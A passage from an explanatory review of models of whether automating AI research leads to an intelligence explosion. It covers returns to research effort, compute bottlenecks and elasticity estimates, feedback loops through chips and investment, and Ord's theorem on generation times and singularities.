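To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. In 95 per cent of draws, the efficiency returns lay between 0.45 and 2.52, while the much wider range for the capability returns ran from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns were above 1, which gives an explosion, in 49 per cent of draws. Only the efficiency returns fell short in 37 per cent, only the capability returns in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent. He stresses that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

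He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80 per cent of draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. But this ranking also depends on METR's tasks being a fair sample of research. The estimate of efficiency returns divides one growth rate by another, the shortcut that proved unreliable for chess, and the two rates come from different periods.

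The model leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. It also treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient at choosing what to study. If such judgement led to discoveries that no amount of ordinary research labour would produce, the model would underestimate the chance of an explosion.

### Discoveries within reach of AI

Tadepalli describes research as tasks that someone has to perform again and again. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, look instead at the discoveries still to be made. They compare improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach them all, whereas AI agents, systems that work through a task without supervision, pick quickly but reach only the lower branches. If agents can reach a share h of the apples, the share left on the tree is

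h·e^(−H−M) + (1 − h)·e^(−H)

where H is the search effort of people and M that of the agents. (Cunningham and Shetty write h as λ.) The agents' effort appears only in the first term, so no amount of it affects the apples above their reach.

Cunningham and Shetty write that one agent can be as good as one human, but "two agents are not as good as two humans". Suppose agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples and search three times as fast as people for the same money. After half a unit of spending, agents working alone leave 53 per cent of the apples unpicked, and people working alone leave 61 per cent. After one unit, agents leave 43 per cent and people 37 per cent. After two units, agents leave 40 per cent and people 14 per cent. Doubling the spending on agents from one unit to two therefore gains only three percentage points.

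This directly challenges the assumption that research labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency. More copies of the same system bring a burst of progress and then add almost nothing until a new generation of AI can do harder research. After each burst, progress falls back to the pace people can sustain.

Cunningham and Shetty support this with examples from the spring of 2026 and earlier. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes, and the 20 or so that helped made training about 11 per cent faster in total. In a public contest to train a model as good as GPT-2 in the shortest time, entrants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Two of the improvements made with AI used standard programming techniques and saved about 1 per cent each, whereas Muon, a new training method devised by people,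 saved 21 per cent.

That last comparison is somewhat unfair because Muon arrived in October 2024, when a training run still took 31 minutes and larger gains were left to find. The examples also describe the agents of that time, and in the model each new generation can do things its predecessors could not.

Agents can also work on the software that produces the next generation of agents. In that case progress sustains itself if

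(density of apples at the agents' present reach) × (gain in reach per apple picked) > 1

If raising the agents' reach by one point brings two points' worth of new apples within range, and each point's worth raises the next generation's reach by 0.6 points, the product is 1.2 and each step up is larger than the last. If apples are sparser higher up, so that one point of reach brings only one point's worth within range, the product is 0.6 and the steps shrink. The loop can therefore start where apples are dense and stall higher up. Nobody has measured these densities for AI research, and Cunningham and Shetty call the self-improvement version of their model a proof of concept. They also assume that agents are plentiful, so their model has no counterpart to Tadepalli's condition on efficiency.

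### Growth spurts

A similar stall can happen if AI speeds up only some of the algorithms that make up an AI system. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a system that needs two processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and A is the efficiency of the whole. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, A is 1. If AI can improve only the second process, raising A₂ tenfold, to 20, lifts A to 1.8, and raising it to infinity lifts A only to 2. While A₂ is still low, the feedback loop may be strong enough for progress to accelerate, but the first process soon uses nearly all the resources.

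Some algorithms also have little room left to improve. If a program already runs at half a chip's maximum speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes little compute, as in making a finished model run faster. It should help less with new model designs, which researchers can judge only after training that takes a lot of compute.

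Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, thinks such limits will dominate. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he argues that agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on test text, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He thinks more than nine-tenths of the difficulty in the last stages of training lies in getting the final 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at something else. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. This is one practitioner's judgement, but METR's separately scored tasks would hardly measure the kind of work he describes.

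### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also become very good at AI research without improving as quickly at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so only they affect whether progress in AI software accelerates.

Broad capabilities will accelerate along with software only if software gains keep carrying over to them. Suppose the feedback loop gives software a growth exponent p of 1.2, so that each 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises its growth rate by 0.2 per cent. If the same rise weakens the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent, software accelerates while broad capabilities do not. Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if other fields lack training data. They accept that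 the division between software and other fields is too sharp, since a narrow acceleration would probably also cover much of mathematics and programming.

### Where automatic checking supplies data

Mathematics and programming are unusual because a computer can often check an answer without human help. An AI system can attempt many problems, keep the solutions that pass and train on them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports an experiment that compared systems with and without an independent check. The systems had to continue data produced by a hidden mechanism. One that repeatedly trained on its own unchecked output stayed at 54 per cent accuracy, although its answers always agreed with the evidence it had accepted. Two versions with an independent check reached almost 100 per cent.

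*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counted 55 systems that improve themselves in a loop and compared how many there were in each of 22 domains. These systems were concentrated in domains where results are easy to check, even after allowing for how capable AI already was in each domain. Eight domains had none. The paper concludes that "Verification, not capability, sets the frontier". A count of existing systems can't quite show that, because researchers may have started with the fields where success is easiest to demonstrate.

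In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were trained on mathematics and received a reward when a program confirmed that the final answer was correct. Others were trained on open-ended conversation and received rewards from a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer.

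| | Mathematics test | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 72% correct | 4% win rate |
| Mathematics with automatic checking | 80% | 30% |
| Conversation with predicted preferences | 79% | 61% |

Practice on checkable problems carried over to conversation, but only to about half the level that direct practice reached. More checkable data did not close the gap. An existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, also had a win rate of 30 per cent.

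The last row of the table supports the opposite view. Practice in conversation improved the model's mathematics almost as much as practice in mathematics did, although the model never saw a correct answer. Automatic checking is therefore not the only source of a useful training signal. But the second model had learned from a large collection of human preferences, so people still supplied the signal indirectly. Another language model also judged the conversations, and the results may not hold for much larger systems.

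### Whether a shortage of data would stop an explosion

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. He says that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that most work gives them nothing to practise on. Programmers have left behind their code, but other professions have mostly left descriptions and advice. No record exists of the steps in closing an investment deal or negotiating with an armed group, so even an AI that needed only a thousandth as much data would have nothing to learn them from.

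Reed doesn't think simulations can make up for missing data, because AI researchers in a data centre could not tell whether a simulated task resembles the real one. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Some information, such as what customers will want, does not exist until someone offers them a product.

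Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the best answer to the problem of fields short of data. Training methods transfer well between fields, even though the trained systems do not. The same method trained systems to master chess and Go, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for sound and images. If automated researchers found a method that learns from as few examples as people do, a few months of messy real-world data might be enough to train systems for most jobs.

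Reed replies that nobody could recognise such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. The historical examples support Forethought's view that methods transfer, but in each case developers had plenty of games, text or recordings to learn from, so none shows that a method would work in a field with almost no data. This disagreement is about broad capabilities, so Reed could be right even if progress in AI software itself accelerated.

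AI companies are much better placed to collect data on AI research than on other work, because they employ the experts and can watch the results. Even so, Forethought accepts that a lack of data may delay the automation of AI research. Examples of good research judgement are rare, unlike examples of code. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, says the work depends on scarce human experts and that rushing it produces "slop".

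Forethought expects two further difficulties once AI does the research. AI systems have learned today's techniques from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but no such material will exist for techniques that AI invents. Data better than the best human work will also be harder to make, because developers can no longer get it by copying experts. Forethought argues that these difficulties would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. If every step takes 50 per cent longer, steps of 4, 3.5 and 3 months become 6, 5.25 and 4.5 months, and each is still shorter than the last.

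The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the handicap stays the same size. With r at 1.4, as in the earlier example, each doubling of efficiency would otherwise take 0.87 times as long as the one before, so a handicap that grew by 15 per cent per doubling would cancel the acceleration. Forethought does not measure whether the handicap would grow.

Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* suggests that better data rather than better algorithms may account for most of the measured gains in software. Forethought considers this plausible and acknowledges that its own forecasts extrapolate those gains. If much of the improvement came from collecting ever better human work, the same research effort might yield less once AI has passed the human level. By Tadepalli's estimate, a fall of only 7 per cent in the efficiency returns would bring them below 1.

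## Limited computing power and feedback through hardware and investment

Automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas, because testing an idea in AI research usually means training a model and measuring how well it does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's compute for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and the rest into the final training of its models. In a software-driven explosion, the number of automated researchers multiplies while the stock of chips stays the same, so each researcher has less compute for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour.

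### When a shortage of experiments stops an explosion

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out the conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They change Jones's equation so that research effort, F, depends on both labour L and experimental compute K:

dA/dt = δ·F(K, L)^λ·A^(1−β)

As before, AI supplies labour in proportion to A, while K stays fixed. The outcome depends on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. σ could plausibly be high because researchers can reduce the experiments they need by dropping weak ideas early, designing better tests or trying things out on small models. It could also be low, because they eventually have to test each idea at a scale where the result counts.

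| σ between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β, so r must exceed 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)·λ > β, so r must exceed 1/(1 − γ) |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas must get easier to find |

In the middle row, γ is the percentage by which research effort rises with 1 per cent more compute.

If σ is above 1, labour can eventually replace compute, and the usual growth condition applies. If σ is below 1, the number of chips caps research effort, just as tasks that only people can do cap it. A can then keep accelerating only if each advance makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible, because it would allow a human research team of constant size to cause an explosion.

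When σ is exactly 1 and compute has stopped growing, r has to exceed 3 if γ is two-thirds, the weight that Ho and Whitfill give to compute. All their estimates of r fall below this threshold.

A σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but the ceiling may be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson calculates that with a σ of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and compute start with equal weight, research effort can rise to at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level, which is 2 times for a σ of 0.5, about 30 times for 0.83 and 512 times for 0.9.

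The feedback weakens long before research effort reaches the ceiling. Growth accelerates only while the product of r and the percentage gain in research effort from 1 per cent more labour is above 1. The following table shows how this product falls when σ is 0.83 and r is 3.

| AI labour | Research effort | Gain from 1% more labour | r × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.39% | 1.2 |
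| 32 | 4.2 | 0.33% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 0.28% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 0.20% | 0.6 |
| unlimited | 32 | 0 | 0 |

Growth accelerates until labour has risen 32-fold, but by then the growth rate of A is at most a third higher than at the start, if λ is no more than 1. The jump in labour at full automation could matter more. If automation multiplied labour a thousandfold at once, research effort would immediately rise about tenfold, but the feedback would then be too weak to accelerate growth.

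### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu infer σ from how companies responded to prices, because nobody has yet multiplied research labour a thousandfold while keeping compute fixed. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of compute leads a company to use 2 per cent more compute per employee, σ is 2. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, for 27 yearly observations in total.

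They estimate σ in two ways, using either the raw amount of research compute or the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models that this compute could support. The second measure accounts for the possibility that a useful test may need more compute as models grow. Better algorithms don't increase this number, because they make compute equally more effective for experiments and for full training runs.

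| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two methods therefore support opposite conclusions about a software-driven explosion.

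They disagree because compute became cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the relevant input is raw compute, they bought more of it as it became cheaper, which suggests that it replaces labour easily. If large experiments matter instead, companies kept paying for them even though their cost rose faster than wages, which suggests that researchers can't do without them.

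Whitfill and Wu say their checks all give similar results, but the 0.89 in the last row is on the other side of the threshold from 2.58. The difference might take a long time to show in practice, because with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 caps research effort at more than 300 times its starting level.

The data have more serious problems. The staff numbers do not separate researchers from other employees, some of the wage figures come from job advertisements, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using. Above all, they had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024.

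This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data cannot show what happens when it changes. The second estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. The estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments suggests that a third is much too low. Using the wrong ratio would distort σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

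Whitfill and Wu also give a reason to doubt the first estimate of σ, which was 2.58. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but it fell to about zero. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably call the findings inconclusive.

Even if large experiments are essential, researchers may learn to get more from small ones. A laboratory that can predict the result of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed factor like this speeds up progress but doesn't change the growth condition. If automated researchers keep getting better at such predictions, however, the number of useful experiments grows with A even though the number of chips does not. Eth and Davidson argue similarly that better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for experiments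 and training runs. These savings remove the limit only if experiments that match the performance of earlier systems can still guide later research.

### Testing the limit directly

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical data, and that experiments would now teach them more. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves software. They also suggest testing how often algorithms developed on small training runs still work on large ones. If small runs are a good guide, a shortage of compute will matter less. But a test at the largest scale needs as much compute as a leading company's biggest training run, so very few organisations could do it.

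Cunningham and colleagues propose assigning both labour and compute at random, and suggest using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. An even cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Such small changes would reveal little about σ. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5, by 41 per cent if σ is 1 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2. A manager could hardly tell these results apart, even though adding labour alone runs into a low ceiling if σ is 0.5 and has no ceiling if σ is 1 or 2. A tenfold increase in labour would separate them more clearly, raising research effort to 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times its starting level, respectively. AI agents make such a large experiment more practical. A short trial might still underestimate σ, because a team that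 suddenly receives ten times the labour has had no time to reorganise its work around scarce compute.

### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Limited compute may also reduce the benefit of better algorithms once they are found. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that language model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where these gains came from.

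Researchers removed individual improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested made a small model only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the standard network design before the transformer. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes brings the total to about 76 times. The original estimate was about 22,000 times, roughly 290 times higher.

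Most of this gap disappears if some improvements help more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the size of training runs in 2023 gives a factor of 352.

Another 3.7-fold gain came from a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Improvements that help about equally at every size contributed only a further 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of it when measured in doublings.

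If this is right, part of what looks like progress in algorithms results from growing compute, and the growth rate of A, which enters every estimate of r, depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of their network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those.

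*Algorithmic progress in language models* had found negligible changes in how steeply performance improves with compute. It fitted curves to the results of many historical models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues tested this more directly by training the competing designs side by side.

But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns, and a typical large training run in 2023 used about a million times as much compute as the smallest runs in their fit. They also concede that a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gains if the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers is 25 per cent larger or smaller than they measured, but the exact figure of 352 is much less certain.

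For a software-driven explosion, the worst case is that better algorithms eventually stop helping until compute grows. Modellers usually assume that capability C equals A·T, where T is training compute, so that doubling either has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues give a contrasting example:

C = min(A, T)·T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, as in the usual model. Raising A to 1,000 does not raise capability further, because it has already reached its limit of T². Software, as measured by A, could therefore improve at an accelerating rate while AI's capability stayed the same.

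Cunningham and colleagues present this as an extreme case and offer a good reply to it. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. Developers whose compute stopped growing, or an AI system that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips, would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much past improvements help small models, which doesn't show what a field devoted to small models could have discovered.

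Some evidence suggests that progress is possible at a modest scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2's performance is a fixed target far below that of today's leading models, so these gains didn't require ever larger training runs. But the gains don't show how far a whole field could get on fixed compute, since some of the ideas may have come from work on larger models.

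The opposite danger is that researchers with little compute will overlook important ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could even reduce performance in small runs but improve it in large ones. Laboratories that test only at small scale would discard it.

### Feedback through chips

The analysis so far assumes fixed compute, but AI could also help to increase it. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes one feedback loop through software and two through hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the manufacturing equipment. Better chips then run more and better AI researchers. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also take over the physical work, from mining raw materials to building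 and running factories, so the number of chips grows.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it accelerates alone | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about three months | 50% | 10^13 |
| Chip technology | Producing a new stock of chips, many months | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building factories, years | 80% | 10^5 |

Capturing all of the sun's energy from space would add another factor of 10^9 to the last row. The percentages assume that AI has already automated the work in question and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere, so they concern the growth condition rather than the starting condition.

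Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate software research first, because AI companies can record their own work as training data and the research happens entirely on computers. Chip research would come later, because much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to apprentices outside the AI companies and its experiments are physical. Chip production would come last because it requires advanced robots.

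This order leads to three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion needs both of these and AI-run chip production. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent with the software and chip-technology loops together, and at 90 per cent with all three. If the software loop proves too weak, an explosion could therefore still happen, but later and more slowly.

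Their case for chip technology relies on a high r. Historically, each doubling of research inputs produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those inputs include equipment as well as people's work, so AI labour alone would achieve less, and chip makers will also get closer to physical limits. An r of 5 still leaves much more room for these corrections than the estimates for software do.

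The argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can build every part of the supply chain, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Output then grows exponentially even if robots never improve, and any improvement in their design raises the growth rate. Scarce raw materials would slow this growth, though innovation has so far more than made up for such shortages. The reasoning is sound once robots can do all the work. The 80 per cent figure does not include the chance that robots will remain unable to do a few essential jobs for a long time.

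If σ is low, automated researchers can't do without experiments, so research effort can grow only as fast as compute. That limit would prevent an explosion if the stock of chips were fixed, but not if AI kept enlarging it, as it does in the chip loops.

### Loops that accelerate only together

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the same odds for the separate loops and draws on mathematical work by the economists Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for any number of research sectors that help one another.

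As Cunningham and colleagues present it, the condition uses a table of numbers called a feedback matrix. Each entry is an elasticity. It gives the percentage by which one sector's speed of improvement rises when the level of some sector rises by 1 per cent. For a software sector and a chip sector, the matrix might look like this:

| | Software level up 1% | Chip level up 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software improvement | +0.8% | +0.4% |
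| Speed of chip improvement | +0.3% | +0.7% |

If there were only one sector, the matrix would be a single number, the growth exponent p, and growth would accelerate if p exceeded 1. Here the exponent is 0.8 for software alone and 0.7 for chips alone, so growth in each would slow down without the other.

Suppose that software improves by 4 per cent and chips by 3 per cent. The speed of software improvement rises by 0.8 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.4 per cent, and that of chip improvement by 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3 per cent. In both sectors the speed rises 1.1 times as much as the level, so both growth rates increase. The factor 1.1 is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a mix of changes whose proportions stay the same. Growth accelerates when the largest eigenvalue is above 1.

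When two sectors would each slow down alone, growth accelerates if the product of their effects on each other is larger than the product of their shortfalls from 1. Software falls short by 0.2 and chips by 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. Their effects on each other, 0.4 and 0.3, multiply to 0.12, so growth accelerates. If both cross-effects were half as strong, their product would be 0.03, the largest eigenvalue would fall to 0.93, and growth would slow down.

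Software research and chips must each improve the other for feedback between them to produce acceleration. If software research improved chips but better chips did not help software research, the product of the two effects would be zero, however strong the first effect was.

The condition applies only to the strengths at a given moment. If experiments become scarce or researchers run out of easy ideas, the entries shrink and the eigenvalue can drop below 1 again.

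Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assume full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years.

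The shortcut makes the 5 per cent figure less surprising. If software had an exponent of 0.95 and chips 0.7, the product of their shortfalls from 1 would be only 0.015, so cross-effects of 0.13 in each direction would be enough for acceleration. When software research alone is close to the threshold, weak feedback from the rest of the economy can be enough to cross it.

Full automation of software research is by far the stronger assumption, because the simulation starts from it instead of predicting when it will happen. The six years therefore start at full automation, not today. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough, so the speed of automation is another condition for an explosion.

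Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* identifies another weakness in the growth models that economists usually apply to automated research. In these models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. But some steps of a project have to wait for the results of others, and adding researchers can't shorten that wait. Epoch AI still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but models without such limits probably predict it too early.

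### Money, factories and public opposition

The economic loop can operate within a single company or across the whole economy. A better AI product brings in more revenue, the company buys more chips and data, and these produce a better product. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens in AI companies. To see whether it leads to acceleration, they add up three strengths, which in an invented example might be:

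- 0.7 for software research that improves AI, which then improves software research
- 0.2 for output that pays for training compute and data
- 0.15 for output that pays for compute to run experiments and automated researchers

The total is 1.05, so progress accelerates, although software alone would be well below the threshold. The calculation assumes that a 1 per cent rise in output brings a 1 per cent rise in the rate at which companies add compute and data. The second strength doesn't depend on better algorithms, so AI could in principle accelerate progress just by making the economy richer, if its effect on output were large enough.

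Available evidence suggests this effect on the wider economy is still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

Revenue at AI companies grows much faster, roughly tripling each year, but outside investors still fund most of their spending. Investors can therefore speed up the feedback loop by paying for chips before AI has earned the money. They can also interrupt it if they lose confidence, even while the technology is still improving.

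Factories add delays that money can't easily remove. A manufacturer can start producing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. If building a new factory takes three years, a six-year explosion allows only two rounds of feedback through new factories. Most of the acceleration would then have to come from software, better chip designs and existing factories. AI might shorten these delays, but only once it is useful in construction and manufacturing.

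Political opposition can also slow the growth of compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

Finally, companies could run out of money to invest before AI has raised economic output enough to supply more. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, far faster than any economy. Cheaper chips account for some of that growth and rising budgets for the rest, but budgets can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. If spending on AI equalled 1 per cent of a country's output and tripled every year while output barely grew, it would equal all of that output in a little over four years.

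## How long each round of improvement takes

New chip factories take years to build. A better algorithm also takes time to speed up research, because someone has to test it, build it into a new AI system and put that system to work. The growth equation dA/dt = k·A^p leaves out this delay. In the equation, every gain in A immediately speeds up research, which raises A again.

Ord argues that equations of this kind hide a condition. AI improves in rounds, and a round ends when an improved system starts work on the next improvement. He calls the length of a round the generation time, a term researchers already use for populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. A continuous equation is a good approximation when rounds are very short. If a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, for example, feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, which listeners often don't notice.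 But rounds of AI improvement can last months or years.

### When infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time

If each round adds a finite amount to A, however large, A is still finite after any finite number of rounds. A can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds end before then.

Ord's singularity theorem turns this into an exact condition. A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if

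- the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total, and
- A grows without bound as the number of rounds increases.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds end before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If A has a ceiling, it can't become infinite however many rounds there are.

If both conditions hold and all the rounds together take 24 months, A becomes infinite at month 24. Since A grows without bound, for every finite level there is a round that takes A past it, and that round ends before month 24.

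The following table compares two cases that start with A at 2. In the first, every round takes six months and squares A. In the second, the rounds take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and each adds 1 to A.

| Months | Fixed rounds that square A | Shrinking rounds that add 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 16 | 3 |
| 18 | 256 | 4 |
| 21 | 256 | 5 |
| 23.98 | 256 | 12 |
| 24 | 65,536 | infinite |
| 60 | 2^1024 | – |

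After five years of squaring, A is 2^1024, a 309-digit number, and it remains finite on every later date. With shrinking rounds, A passes every finite level within two years, even though the first ten rounds add only 10.

The second case also shows how hard the condition on time is to meet, because its 20th round lasts one minute and its 30th about 0.06 seconds.

Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough. If the length of the nth round is proportional to 1/n, as in Moravec's model of machine generations, the total time grows without limit. Shortening each round by a fixed percentage, as in Solomonoff's halving model, is more than enough to keep the total finite. For example, if each round is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, all the rounds together take ten times as long as the first.

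Larger gains cannot make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. Ord imagines a system that multiplies A by 2^A in every round but never reaches a singularity, because the length of its rounds shrinks only as 1/n. A system whose gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on does reach one if the length of its rounds shrinks as 1/n^1.01, though this would take about a century if the first round took 12 months.

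A delay in Jones's equation also prevents A from becoming infinite in a finite time. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, the difficulty of research depends on the present level of A, but the amount of AI labour depends on the level some months ago, because an improvement adds to the workforce only after deployment. With a delay of three months, the labour available over the next three months depends only on levels that A has already reached. Those levels are finite, so A remains finite for those three months, then for the following three, and so on.

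Any fixed delay therefore removes the singularity, but growth can still be extremely fast. The paper's example uses the values of λ and β from Chan and colleagues, which give r = 1.39. Without a delay, A becomes infinite in about 17 months. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold improvement becomes a millionfold one in that time.

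### Generation time and doubling time

Forecasters usually track the doubling time of AI progress, which combines the length of a round with the size of its gain:

doubling time = generation time / number of doublings per round

A one-second round that doubles A has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. In the squaring example, A doubles once in the first round and 512 times in the tenth. The doubling time falls from six months to less than nine hours, but the generation time is still six months, so there is no singularity.

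A doubling time that shrinks towards zero means that growth is faster than exponential, but only the generation time shows whether a singularity is possible. Suppose a measure of AI rises by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If this pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05·t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Ord thinks many readers of the economic models would mistake this for a curve heading to infinity.

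### Loops that last from seconds to decades

The generation time depends on which part of an AI system the loop improves. In Ord's examples, an AI agent can redesign scaffolding (the prompts, tools and other software around a model) in seconds. Better pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades.

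The shortest loops can satisfy the theorem's condition on time but probably not its condition on growth. A model could rewrite its own scaffolding thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. A new model might allow further gains from scaffolding, but then the speed of improvement depends on how often new models arrive. For example, if scaffolding triples a model's performance within a week and the next model arrives three months later, the next burst of progress has to wait for that model to be trained.

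### The case that training sets a floor

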